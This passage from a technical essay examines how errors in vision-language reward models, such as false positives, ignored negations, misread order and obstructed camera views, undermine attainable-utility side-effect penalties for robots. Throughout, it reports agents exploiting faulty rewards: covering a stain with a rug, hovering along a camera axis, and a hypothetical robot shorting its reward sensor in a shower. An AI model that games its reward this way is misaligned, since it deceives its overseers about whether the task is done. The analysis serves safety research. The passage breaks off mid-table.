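| Neglect of order or completeness | "The stove is off and the pan is in the cupboard" | The pan is in the cupboard, but the stove is on |
| Unfamiliar rendering | "The vase is standing on the table" | It is, but the simulator draws it as a colored square |
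| Camera position | "The cup is on the shelf" | The robot holds the cup in front of the shelf |
| Exploitation by a trained agent | "The floor is clean" | The robot has pulled the rug over the stain |

Exploitation arises from the score's other mistakes, because an agent that learns from the score will find those mistakes and repeat the behavior that they over-reward.

### Similar wording and similar scenes

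Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested for several of these errors directly. They used three games: Crafter, which was also used in the ELLM experiments; Minigrid, where an agent has to visit objects in a given order; and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about collecting keys and treasure. The agent had a fixed list of written instructions, and CLIP scored how well its behavior matched the current one. One version of the reward was based on only the latest image, and the other, adapted from ELLM, on a short stretch of play. Huang and colleagues first trained CLIP further on expert play, with 80,000 examples for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

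Huang and colleagues then took recordings with matching instructions and altered either the recording or the instruction so that the two no longer matched. Playing a recording backward, for example, turns climbing down a ladder into climbing up it. The scores stayed high, even though the extra training had included pairs like these as examples of mismatches. They think cosine similarity depends more on shared words than on what changes in the game. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word but lead to very different states. ELLM's confusion of chopping trees with chopping grass fits this explanation.

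Lee and colleagues made a larger attempt with RoboReward, which learned partly from successful videos paired with instructions that the robot had not followed. A language model wrote those instructions from a description of each video, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot also served as a failed attempt to clean the pot. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 graded examples. Their benchmark uses 2,831 further examples with task descriptions that did not appear in training, and a person checked each one. The error in the table is the average distance between a model's grade and the correct one, on the scale from 1 to 5.

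| Rank out of 22 | Model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.85 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| 6 | GPT-5.2 | 0.89 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| 12 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.92 |

Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to filter the benchmark's generated examples, and the people who checked those examples could read the model's explanations. This may partly explain GPT-5 mini's high rank.

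An average error also doesn't show whether failures get full marks. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a towel, although the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel in the last frame. It also gave a 5 to a robot that missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, but a 2 to a robot that opened the drawer. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the video of the closed drawer, the description included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. They suspect that the model fills in the usual course of an action from partial evidence.

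*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are. It collected 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen sources and asked thirteen models whether each had succeeded. It scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 0.77. The models did reasonably well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and much worse when it depended on whether two things touched. On assembly tasks with small parts, no model scored above 0.60.

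The two benchmarks rank models differently. Gemini 3 Flash came first in FailBench but twelfth in Lee and colleagues' ranking. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62 in FailBench, while the Qwen model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.68. The other four graders in FailBench fine-tuned to detect failures also did no better than their base models. A designer can't assume that a grader trained for robots will work better than its base model on scenes that differ from its training data.

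When these models misjudge an attempt, they tend to mistake failure for success. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning behind a small share of Gemma 4's errors and found that the model often raised a doubt but resolved it in the robot's favor. In one video, an apple falls on the way to a bowl and isn't visible in any later frame, yet the model reported seeing it in the bowl. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, saw the same tendency in GPT-5 mini, which labeled many failed and half-finished attempts as successes.

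The newest of these tests includes much stronger models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. Choosing the best of several finished attempts has become fairly easy. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of the tasks, while a random choice would be right less than half the time.

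Misplaced objects remain hard for models to detect. The general-purpose models detected drops fairly often, but when a robot set an object down neatly in the wrong place, they reported a setback hardly more often than at any other moment. A drop looks like a failure in any task, but a model has to check the destination against the instruction to tell a neat misplacement from progress.

### Negation

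Huang and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs in which a recording showed an agent doing what the instruction said not to do. The score stayed high. A CLIP score for "there is no glass on the floor" may therefore rise when glass is on the floor, because the picture then shows both the glass and the floor that the sentence mentions.

That experiment tested only fine-tuned CLIP models, and the evidence on newer models is less direct. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, recorded a robot that was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table "without colliding with the bowl". The lid hit the bowl, a side effect the instruction had forbidden. All three reward models they tested, including one that queries GPT-5, kept raising the reward through the collision.

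The models may have failed to account for the word "without", or they may have failed to detect the collision. A second video suggests that undetected events are at least part of the reason. In it, a robot poured nuts onto a plate and spilled some beside it. Two of the three models kept raising the reward in this video too, although its instruction contained no negation. Tian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with those of human evaluators. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts as people did. On tasks with tools, which depend more on how carefully the robot works, the figure was only 52% to 62%, not far above guessing.

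### Order and completeness

Huang and colleagues tested whether the score depends on the order of events by joining two recordings and their two instructions, then swapping the order of either the recordings or the instructions. They tested for completeness by removing one of the two recordings or instructions. The scores were high in both tests. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could thus earn a reward for just picking up the tool.

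An experiment in Montezuma's Revenge measured the damage from ignoring the order of the instructions, using a program that read the player's exact position instead of CLIP. All agents also received a reward for novelty. When the program rewarded the steps only in the right order, the agent learned to leave through the correct door in every run. When it rewarded them in any order, the success rate was 17%, because the agent kept walking to the door, which was the last instruction, without first getting the key that opens it.

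Training can help models judge incomplete attempts. When Lee and colleagues left the shortened videos out of training, their smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.08. But tracking the state of a task from moment to moment is harder than judging a finished attempt. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested this tracking by marking when each task condition became true and when it stopped being true, then checking whether the evaluators' scores rose and fell at the right times.

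No evaluator detected the falls reliably. When given a whole video in order, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24% of them, and 74% of the falls it reported were real. When given two images at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of the falls it reported were real. Stronger general-purpose models did better. With whole videos, Claude Opus 5.5 detected 24% of the falls, Claude Sonnet 5.5 detected 11% and Claude Haiku 5.5 detected 8%. Among specialized reward models, larger versions did about as well as smaller ones.

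The evaluators were somewhat better at detecting when a robot undid something it had already achieved. Robometer detected more than half of these losses. In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over. Five of the nine evaluators shown for this video lowered their scores when the shelf fell, while two ended with higher scores than before.

Many of these models seem to have learned that tasks advance as time passes. For nearly two thirds of the evaluators, scores tracked elapsed time more closely than task progress on most videos where an attempt stalled or went backward. This weakens the evidence for *TOPReward*, which rests largely on scores that rise in the right order during successful attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues also looked at two groups of failed attempts, where the robot's motion had no effect or broke a condition of the task. *TOPReward*'s method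 gave at least half of them a final score as high as a typical completed attempt's. Robometer, which *TOPReward* had slightly outperformed at tracking progress, made this mistake much less often.

### Unfamiliar rendering

Minigrid's abstract shapes look nothing like the photographs CLIP learned from. Even after the extra training, only about 70% of the rewards that Huang and colleagues' models gave on Minigrid test examples were correct, compared with about 98% in Crafter. The agents also often reached a goal without getting the reward, so this mismatch produces many false negatives as well as false positives. Rocamonde and colleagues' simulated humanoid had a milder form of the same problem, and learned to kneel far more often once it had realistic colors.

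Newer models handle simulated scenes much better. In FailBench, the average score was about one percentage point higher on simulated attempts than on real ones, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both. But these simulators show recognizable robots and objects, so the result is weak evidence about how the models would handle a world made of triangles and squares.

Performance still varies greatly between sets of recordings. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 had an average error of 0.28 on one collection of robot videos and 1.37 on another. The collections differ in robots, tasks and cameras as well as appearance, so rendering may explain only part of this gap. A benchmark average is also a poor guide to how a model will score a particular living room.

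### Camera position

A camera image leaves out depth and anything hidden behind another object. In one FailBench video, a robot tries to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closes. The grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views clearly show them still on the table. Gemma 4 received all three views and judged the attempt a success.

Liang, Lin and colleagues compared clear and obstructed views of the same attempts, so that only the camera changed. They scored how well a model detects both rises and falls in the task's state, where 1 is perfect. With an obstructed view, the score dropped from 0.62 to 0.56 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.56 to 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing which camera was the main one also altered the models' answers more often than rerunning the same input did.

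As tested, none of the 27 evaluators could indicate that a view showed too little to judge. When a view showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the evaluators that compared two images still reported progress. A low score can therefore mean that the vase is broken or that a chair is blocking the view, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the vase was visible.

### What a trained agent does with the errors

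With a single camera, every point along a line of sight appears at the same spot in the image. In a small student experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a red target, and the model Gemma 3 scored images from one camera. More than 80% of the arm's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's viewing axis, where the gripper seemed to be at the target. The gripper reached the target in 7% of attempts.

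Huang and colleagues saw something similar in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent was supposed to get a key and leave the room, but it earned rewards in large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. Agents also tended to repeat easy movements that earned rewards, such as walking in one direction, instead of attempting the well-timed jumps that the instructions required.

Across the three games, the agents with text-scored rewards scored far lower on average than an agent that had no instructions and received extra rewards only for seeing something new. The version that looked at single images scored 49% lower, and the version adapted from ELLM scored 41% lower. An agent with no extra reward also beat both versions in every game, though only barely in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, the agents did worse partly because the instructions didn't cover what to do when zombies attack. That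 doesn't explain the largest gap, which was in Minigrid.

In Crafter, nearly all the rewards were correct on test examples, but the agents still did badly. Test examples come from ordinary play, while an agent in training seeks out states that give rewards. Suppose a room has 100,000 states, ten of which meet the goal, and a score gives a false reward in one state per thousand. The agent can then get a false reward in about 100 states, some of which are probably easier to reach than the goal.

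Newer reward models have this weakness too. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots on fixed visual rewards, including Robometer's, and checked the robots' actions against the simulator's records. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer stood partly open. In another, it had to stack a bright red cube while a blue or slightly different red cube sat nearby. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that training on such a reward can increase both the number of successes and the number of times the robot acts on the wrong object, so a designer who looks only at the success rate would see an improvement and miss the errors.

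### Whether false positives do more harm than false negatives

To separate the effects of the two errors, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with exact rewards and then added errors. One agent didn't receive some of the rewards it had earned. Another received all of them, plus a one-time reward of 0.1 at places unrelated to the instructions. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did. The comparison is not exact, because they set the first error as a share of the rewarded places and the second as a share of the whole map.

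A second experiment gives clearer evidence. In the version of Montezuma's Revenge with exact positions, an agent rewarded only for novelty always learned to reach the exit. Huang and colleagues treat this agent as an extreme case of false negatives, since it never received a reward for following an instruction. When they added small rewards for coming close to each target, the success rate fell to 73%. Those rewards also led the agent into dead ends, because it could still collect one while falling off a cliff near a target.

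They also give a theoretical reason. Treat the text score as a guess $h(s)$ at how much reward the agent can still collect from state $s$. An upper limit on how much the agent loses by learning from this guess includes the term

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\left(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\right)\right]$$

where $\tilde V^*$ is the best value available when the guess is part of the reward, and the average runs over the states that the agent itself visits. If the guess is cautious enough everywhere, this term is zero or negative. If it is too high in some states, the agent is drawn to those states, which makes the term larger. A guess that is too low increases a different term, which averages over the states that the best possible agent would visit. The trained agent can't make that term worse by seeking out the errors.

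Du and colleagues' results with ELLM suggest the opposite, probably because their agent was only exploring. Huang and colleagues' agents had to complete a fixed series of steps, where a wrong turn only set them back. Huang and colleagues also found that their version of ELLM lost its advantage in unmodified Crafter, without the simplified actions and internal game records the original used. They acknowledge that their tasks, with very few true rewards, may exaggerate the harm from false ones.

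## What those errors do to the penalty

No published experiment appears to have measured how scoring errors affect an AUP penalty, but much of the effect can be derived from the formula. The derivations below use hypothetical scores.

### How far small errors can move the penalty

Let $e$ be the largest difference, in any state, between a sentence's score and the reward that state should get. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves how much a difference of $e$ can change an action value. The paper is about how an agent can reuse what it has learned when its rewards change, but the same proof applies when the rewards are wrong.

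Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between the correct action values and the ones based on the scores. The two values of an action can differ by at most $e$ in the reward for the next step and by at most $\gamma\Delta$ in everything after it, so

$$\Delta \le e + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

An error of $e$ at every step adds up to $e/(1-\gamma)$, and letting the agent choose a different plan doesn't make the gap any larger.

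AUP subtracts one attainable value from another, and the two can be wrong in opposite directions. If $\hat Q_i$ is the attainable value based on the scores, then for each goal, before normalization,

$$\Big|\,\big|\hat Q_i(s,a)-\hat Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big| - \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|\,\Big| \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

With an $e$ of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.97, the value Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife, the limit is 3.3. The highest attainable value is 33.3 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty can be off by up to a tenth of the full scale. An action reaches this limit if it permanently moves the agent from states that score 0.05 too low to states that score 0.05 too high. AUP could then apply a penalty of 3.3 when the correct penalty is zero.

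Errors that are the same whether the agent acts or waits cancel in the subtraction. For example, if sunset lowers the score of every picture of the room, the score falls in both cases and the difference stays the same. A constant error also cancels, so only the spread of the errors matters. A model whose scores are all between 0.15 and 0.25 too high has the same limit as one whose errors run from −0.05 to 0.05.

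An error of 0.05 is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but large for raw CLIP similarities. In the earlier example, the whole vase scores 0.30 and the broken one 0.22. At a discount factor of 0.97, this gap of 0.08 produces a difference of 2.7 in attainable value, which is less than the limit of 3.3. Errors of 0.05 could therefore remove the whole penalty for breaking the vase. The bound guarantees some penalty only if $e$ is less than half the gap, or 0.04. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this, because it multiplies the errors and the gap by the same factor.

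The agent also has to learn the attainable values, and its estimates will be somewhat wrong. If each estimate is off by at most $\eta$, the penalty can be off by another $2\eta$. Turner and colleagues used the same doubling to prove that the AUP penalty converges as Q-learning continues. Training shrinks $\eta$ but not the errors in the model's scores, so the penalty converges to the value those scores imply, which may not match what the sentence means.

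The bound also assumes that the agent learned its attainable values in a world that works like the real one. A robot trained in a simulator may misjudge both the effects of its actions and the scores its surroundings would receive. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends this kind of bound to cases where the training world differs from the real one in both respects.

The most serious limitation is that $e$ has to cover every state. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. They considered assuming that the observed reward is never off by more than a small amount, but pointed out that all their examples violate this. In one, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If the model scores a single state 1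 when it should score 0, then $e$ is 1 and the limit is 66.7, twice the largest possible penalty. The bound is then uninformative, even if the model scores every other state perfectly.

### How a false positive hides a loss

The auxiliary policy is the behavior that would best pursue an auxiliary goal. The agent never carries it out, but the attainable value depends on what this policy would achieve. Because the policy follows the score rather than the sentence's intended meaning, it will use any situation that scores well, including one that doesn't meet the goal. After an accident, the best-scoring situation still within reach sets a lower limit on the attainable value.

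Suppose a framed photograph of the vase hangs in the hallway, and a camera image of it scores 0.29 for "the vase is standing on the table". The discount factor is again 0.99. Without the photograph, smashing the vase lowers the goal's attainable value from 30 to 22, which gives a normalized penalty of 0.27. With the photograph, the auxiliary policy would go and look at the picture, so the value falls only to about 29 and the penalty is 0.03. If the photograph is five steps away, the trip lowers the value slightly further, to 28.7.

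The table shows how the penalty for smashing the vase depends on the photograph's score, ignoring the trip.

| Photograph's score | Value if the robot waits | Value after smashing the vase | Normalized penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No photograph | 30 | 22 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 25 | 0.17 |
| 0.29 | 30 | 29 | 0.03 |
| 0.33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |

The last row is quite possible, since a well-lit photograph might match a caption better than a real vase in a dim room. The auxiliary policy would then choose the photograph even while the vase is whole, so breaking the vase would not change the attainable value. AUP would instead penalize throwing away the photograph, because that lowers the value from 33 to 30.

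With the photograph at 0.29, the penalty for each action also depends on the order. If the robot smashes the vase and then throws away the photograph, the attainable value falls by 1 and then by 7. If it throws away the photograph first, the value doesn't change, and smashing the vase then lowers it by 8. The total penalty is 8 either way, but a robot that smashes the vase and leaves the photograph alone receives a penalty of only 1.

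If no photograph existed yet but the robot could print one within 20 steps, the attainable value after smashing the vase would be 27.7, and the normalized penalty would be 0.08 instead of 0.27. The penalty would be lower even if the robot never printed the photograph, because AUP measures the value the robot could attain.

This makes the error harder to notice than errors in task rewards. When a robot arm earns its reward by hovering between the camera and the target, anyone watching can see that something is wrong. But the robot never pursues the auxiliary goal, so observers won't see it look at the photograph. They will only see that it isn't careful with the vase.

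Rescaling the scores doesn't help here either. If 0.30 becomes 1 and 0.22 becomes 0, the photograph's 0.29 becomes 0.875. Smashing the vase then gives a normalized penalty of 0.125, which is larger than the raw penalty but well short of the 1 it should be, and would be without the photograph.

A scoring model can be very accurate on average and still leave the robot such a way out. Suppose it wrongly gives a high score to one state in a thousand, independently of the others. If the robot can still reach 1,000 states after smashing the vase, the chance that at least one of them is a false positive is 63%. With 5,000 states it is 99%. A false positive only matters if the auxiliary policy can stay in that state or keep returning to it, because a score that is too high for one frame while the robot turns around adds almost nothing to a sum over hundreds of steps.

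A fault like the one in the shower would be worse, because it affects every sentence. If the robot could always go to the shower and get the maximum score for every auxiliary goal, it could destroy the vase, the door and the furniture without changing any attainable value much. The penalty would mostly measure how far each action takes the robot from the shower.

The auxiliary policy can't detect such errors by itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that if rewards can be wrong in any pattern, no agent can be sure of doing much better than the worst possible agent. Their proof pairs each world with another in which the observed rewards are the same but the true rewards are reversed. The scores would be the same whether or not the photograph counted as the vase, so the policy needs information from another source to tell these cases apart.

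### When a false negative matters

Most false negatives are harmless because the auxiliary policy maximizes the score, which is also why one false positive is so harmful. If a chair blocks the view of the vase, the score drops, but the auxiliary policy would drive around the chair. The attainable value stays close to 30 as long as the vase scores 0.30 from one viewpoint.

This fails if the intact vase scores low from every viewpoint, as it might in a simulator that draws it as a colored square. If the intact vase scores 0.23 and the broken one 0.22, smashing it lowers the attainable value from 23 to 22, a normalized penalty of 0.04. False negatives can also hide a loss, but only if they affect nearly every view of the intact object.

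These errors can also create a penalty where nothing was lost. Suppose someone asks the robot to paint the wall behind the vase dark green, and the vase scores 0.27 against the new wall. The vase is still intact, but its attainable value falls from 30 to 27 because the robot can't restore the old wall, which gives a normalized penalty of 0.10. *GoalLadder* (2025), which also relies on visual similarity for its rewards, lists a related limitation, that the similarity between two images may not accurately reflect the similarity between the underlying states.

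With several goals, this false penalty can be much larger than the real one. Suppose there are twenty sentences about things in the room, and each scores 0.30 before the robot paints and 0.27 after. The normalized penalty for painting is still 0.10. Smashing the vase affects only one of the sentences, so its penalty is 0.27 divided by 20, or about 0.013. The penalty for painting is therefore more than seven times the penalty for smashing the vase.

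The false penalty also limits how heavily the designer can weight the real one. If painting the wall earns 1 point, the weight $\lambda$ must be below 10, or the false penalty would cancel the reward and the robot would do nothing. The penalty for smashing the vase is then at most about 0.13 points. With correct scores, painting would incur no penalty under these goals, and the designer could choose a much larger weight.

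Changes that the robot can reverse add little to the penalty, even if the model scores them badly. Suppose the robot switches off a lamp, the vase's score drops to 0.25, and switching the lamp back on takes three steps. The auxiliary policy would switch the lamp back on first, so it loses 0.05 per step for three steps, or about 0.15 out of 30, which gives a normalized penalty of 0.005. If the robot broke the lamp and couldn't replace it, the penalty would be 0.17.

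Turner and colleagues' limit on penalties for reversible actions holds even when a reward doesn't match the sentence it was based on. Scoring errors can make AUP penalize permanent changes too heavily, but they can do little to raise the penalty for changes the robot can undo.

Small random errors also make waiting look better than it is, because the absolute value turns errors in both directions into penalties. If an action affects none of the goals, but errors raise half of the attainable values by 1 and lower the other half by 1, the average penalty is 1 even though the errors average zero. The no-op's penalty is still zero.

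### When the model ignores a "not"

A sentence with a negation can fail more completely. For example, the model might score the auxiliary goal "there is no water on the floor" as if it said "there is water on the floor". This mistake is plausible because Huang and colleagues found that CLIP-based scores stayed high when they negated an instruction.

A robot stands next to a bathtub tap. Opening the tap will immediately flood the floor, and the robot has no way to dry it. The discount factor is 0.99 and the scores run from 0 to 1.

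| Reward | Value if the robot waits | Value if it opens the tap | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 1 while the floor is dry | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Misread: 1 while the floor is wet | 99 | 100 | 1 |

With the misread reward, the auxiliary policy would flood the floor as soon as it could. If the robot waits, it can still open the tap on the next step, so it loses only one step of reward. Flooding the floor now therefore barely changes how much of this reward the robot can get, and the penalty is almost zero.

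Taking the absolute value would correct for a goal with the wrong sign if the penalty measured the present match between the room and the sentence, because a gain would count the same as an equal loss. When the correct reward fell from 1 to 0, the misread one would rise from 0 to 1, and the absolute change would be the same.

It doesn't work for attainable values, because reversing a reward also reverses what the best policy tries to do. If $R$ is the correct reward, the misread one is $1-R$, and its attainable value is

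$$V_{1-R}(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \min_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects under the correct goal. The correct attainable value depends on how dry the robot could keep the floor, and the misread one on how wet the robot could make it. Flooding changes the former from 100 to 0 but hardly affects the latter. Turner and colleagues' result on rescaled rewards doesn't apply here, since it allows multiplication only by positive numbers.

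The misread goal does produce large penalties, but for the wrong actions. If the robot permanently caps the only pipe to the bathroom, it can no longer flood the floor, and the attainable value of the misread goal falls from about 99 to 0. AUP would then penalize this repair almost as heavily as it would penalize a flood under the correct goal.

The model may also ignore the negation without reversing the scores. If wet and dry floors score about the same, neither flooding the floor nor capping the pipe changes the attainable value much, so the flood goes unpenalized in this case too.

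The sentence meant to cover floods contributes nothing to the penalty, but other sentences on the list still may. Water could ruin a rug or warp a wooden cabinet, and a sentence about either would lose attainable value if the model scores it correctly. However, AUP averages over all the sentences, which dilutes the penalty for one damaged rug.

### Training finds both kinds of error

AUP involves two optimization processes, which favor different errors. Training the auxiliary policy favors states that score too high, while training the main agent, which does the actual task, favors actions whose penalty is too low.

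In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary task reward, rather than a side-effect penalty, to train a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg. The only reward came from a pretrained vision-language model that judged whether the arm had succeeded. Over five training runs, the reward increased, but the arm never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the arm had just picked up the nut, and it also missed some real successes.

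Under AUP, a policy like this would be the auxiliary policy for "the nut is on the peg". The attainable value would mostly reflect whether the arm can pick up the nut. Losing the nut would lower that value, so AUP would penalize the main agent for it. Snapping off the peg would hardly change the value, because the arm could still pick up the nut.

More training can therefore make the penalty worse. Until an auxiliary policy discovers the photograph in the hallway, its value estimate fully counts the vase, so the penalty for smashing it is about right. Once the policy finds the photograph, the estimate predicts the model's scores more accurately but becomes a less accurate measure of the goal described in the sentence.

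The main agent, by contrast, searches for actions that combine a high task reward with a low penalty, so among equally harmful actions it tends to choose the one whose penalty is most underestimated. Suppose ten routes lead to the same destination, each with a correct penalty of 5, and the errors are spread evenly between −3.3 and 3.3. The errors average zero over the ten routes, but the lowest estimated penalty will be about 2.3 on average. With a hundred routes, it will be about 1.7.

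Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe the same bias in agents that have to keep a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. If $Q_C(s,a)$ is the true expected cost of an action and $\epsilon_a$ is a random error with an average of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a\left(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a\right)\right] \le \min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

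The action with the lowest estimated cost has, on average, a true cost higher than its estimate. Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two standard methods with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training. Actions with high rewards looked safe when they weren't, so the agents chose them and went over the limit.

In their setting the bias can build on itself, because the algorithm uses each underestimate to calculate the costs of earlier actions. AUP avoided part of this problem in SafeLife because Turner and colleagues had frozen the auxiliary network, so the main agent's choices couldn't distort its values any further. But freezing also fixed the network's errors in place, and the main agent had millions of steps to find them, including some in situations the network had rarely been trained on.

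The main agent has less to gain from these errors than an agent that exploits a faulty task reward. The penalty is an absolute value, so with a positive divisor it can't fall below zero. The most an agent can gain from a faulty penalty is to go unpenalized for damage, whereas it can collect a faulty task reward repeatedly. A robot whose penalty misses the vase has no reason to look for vases to break, but it will break one that stands in its way, as it would have done without AUP.

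If every score is within $e$ of the correct reward, the bound of $2e/(1-\gamma)$ covers both searches, because it holds for every state and action. A bound on the average error doesn't guarantee this, because both searches select extreme cases. A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures of a room is therefore weak evidence about the errors that matter for AUP, which occur in the highest-scoring situation that remains after an accident and in the harmful action with the lowest penalty.

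### Whether random goals avoid these problems

A random auxiliary reward has no intended meaning for a model to misinterpret. The number it assigns to the photograph is correct by definition, so $e$ is zero. The reward also contains no negation that a model could ignore, and its definition doesn't depend on whether a vase looks like a vase.

However, an $e$ of zero means only that the penalty is correct for the random goal, and the penalty may still fail to protect the vase. Smashing the vase may leave the best state for a random goal reachable, just as it leaves the photograph reachable. When the goal is a sentence, someone could identify this error by looking at the highest-scoring picture, but the highest-scoring picture for a random goal wouldn't show whether anything had gone wrong.

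Random goals also tend to have a larger learning error $\eta$. A purely random reward in one state can't be used to predict the reward in the next, so such rewards are impractical to learn in a game as large as SafeLife. Even Turner and colleagues' encoder-based rewards became harder to learn when the encoder represented the game with more numbers. In most of their settings, agents with these larger encoders also caused more side effects, which they attributed to badly learned attainable values.

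Text scores have more structure, since two similar pictures of a room usually get similar scores. But with raw similarities, the network has to estimate the attainable values very precisely. If its estimates are off by up to 5% of a value of 30, or 1.5, the difference between two of them can be off by 3, while smashing the vase changes the value by only 8. Text-scored goals can therefore also have a large learning error, on top of the scoring error that random goals don't have.

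A sentence that the model scores incorrectly may still be useful as an auxiliary goal. The misread goal about water on the floor would penalize the robot for wearing out the arm it needs to open the tap, and the vase goal would penalize it for losing access to the hallway with the photograph. Such a goal works somewhat like the one from the SafeLife encoder, which reduced side effects even though nobody chose its meaning either. But a designer who wrote the sentence to protect the vase may assume it does, and leave out other goals that would have protected the vase.

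## Which repairs carry over to the penalty

Researchers have proposed many ways to make text-scored rewards more accurate, but they have tested them mostly on agents that pursue the scored goal as their task. A repair that helps such an agent can still fail in AUP, where the penalty for damage depends on two scores. Let $g$ be the highest score the robot can hold while the goal is true, and $m$ the highest score it can still hold after damage that puts the goal out of reach. The state that earns $m$ is the best impostor. Leaving out travel time, the damage changes the goal's attainable value by

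$$\frac{\max(g-m,\,0)}{1-\gamma}$$

With the photograph of the vase in the hallway, $g$ is 0.30 and $m$ is 0.29, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the penalty for smashing the vase is 1 instead of 8. A repair carries over to the penalty if it lowers $m$ without lowering $g$.

Most repairs make the scoring stricter. If it becomes so strict that even an intact vase never scores, the attainable value is zero whether the robot waits or smashes the vase, so the goal gives no protection. An agent with a task can often work around such false negatives by relying on another reward, which an auxiliary goal doesn't have. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a reward for novelty alone was enough to lead the agent to the exit.

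### Thresholds and discounts for frequent rewards

Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information) to reduce false positives. For an instruction $l$ and a stretch of play $\tau$, it is

$$r(\tau,l) = \max\left(\mathbf{1}\left[p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\right] - p(l),\ 0\right)$$

Here $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity score, $\hat q$ is a threshold, and $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous training round at which that instruction's score passed the threshold. The agent receives the reward once and then moves on to the next instruction. If the score for climbing a ladder keeps passing the threshold while the agent does other things, $p(l)$ grows and the reward for climbing the ladder shrinks.

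Huang and colleagues scored recordings that matched their instructions and aimed to set the threshold so that at least 90% of these recordings would pass. On test examples, 95% to 98% of the true matches passed. (The published pseudocode, read literally, sets a threshold that only about a tenth of the matches would pass. An auxiliary goal that used this threshold would miss most pictures of an intact vase.) This calibration limits false negatives but not false positives, which were common in Minigrid.

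The table shows how much the agents' scores changed compared with the two unrepaired rewards, one for single images and one for short stretches of play.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images, threshold only | −3.5% | +151% | +14% | +54% |
| Single images, full BiMI | +14% | +199% | −15% | +67% |
| Stretches of play, threshold only | +0.6% | +53% | +3.2% | +19% |
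| Stretches of play, full BiMI | +4% | +74% | −12% | +22% |

Minigrid accounts for nearly all of the average gains of 67% and 22%. Agents with full BiMI still scored lower in all three games than an agent rewarded only for novelty. Combining BiMI with the novelty reward gave the best results in Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. Huang and colleagues think the novelty reward keeps the agent exploring between BiMI's rarer rewards.

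They attribute the losses in Crafter to the discount $p(l)$. A player must drink water repeatedly to survive, but the discount treats this repetition as a sign of a faulty signal.

The discount works less well for auxiliary goals, because they describe conditions that should hold all the time. If the vase stands on the table at every step, $p(l)$ is 1 and the reward is always zero. If it stands there 95% of the time, each step earns 0.05, and the goal counts a tenth as much as one that is true half the time. The discount doesn't help against the photograph either, because every state that passes the threshold receives the same $1-p(l)$, whether or not it meets the goal. The once-only rule also has to be dropped, because under it the agent gets the reward for an intact vase on the first step and loses nothing by smashing it on the second.

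The remaining repair is the threshold. The next table applies two thresholds to the vase, using the earlier scores of 0.30 for the whole vase, 0.22 for the broken one, 0.29 for the photograph and 0.27 for the whole vase in front of the repainted wall. Each entry is the normalized penalty for a single goal, and only the first column includes the photograph.

| Reward | Smashing the vase, with the photograph in the hallway | Painting the wall | Smashing the vase after painting |
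|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
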